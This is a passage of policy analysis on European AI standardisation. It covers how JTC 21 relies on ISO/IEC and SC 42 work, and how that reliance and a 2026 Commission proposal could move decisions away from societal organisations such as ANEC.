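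Forums can instead recognise each other's work, so that participants do not have to repeat the same argument. Eight of the 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by May 2025, for example, came from ISO and IEC. JTC 21 also divides some projects with SC 42. The two committees are working in parallel on a classification of AI methods, with ISO in the lead.

Recognition saves the most time for people who can attend the committee that goes first. The four societal organisations have no automatic place at SC 42. ANEC notes that committees outside Europe often do less to include different groups, and asks for more support for under-represented participants in ISO and IEC. Recognition can reduce work while also moving decisions to a committee with fewer critics present.

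Part of the Commission's 2026 proposal could have the same effect. It would allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain safeguards, and let other standards organisations contribute when work is urgent or highly specialised. Small groups might then have to follow those organisations as well. ANEC wants clearer guidance on when European standards work may be moved to outside organisations. This guidance would be more useful if it also required those organisations to admit the four societal organisations before drafting began.
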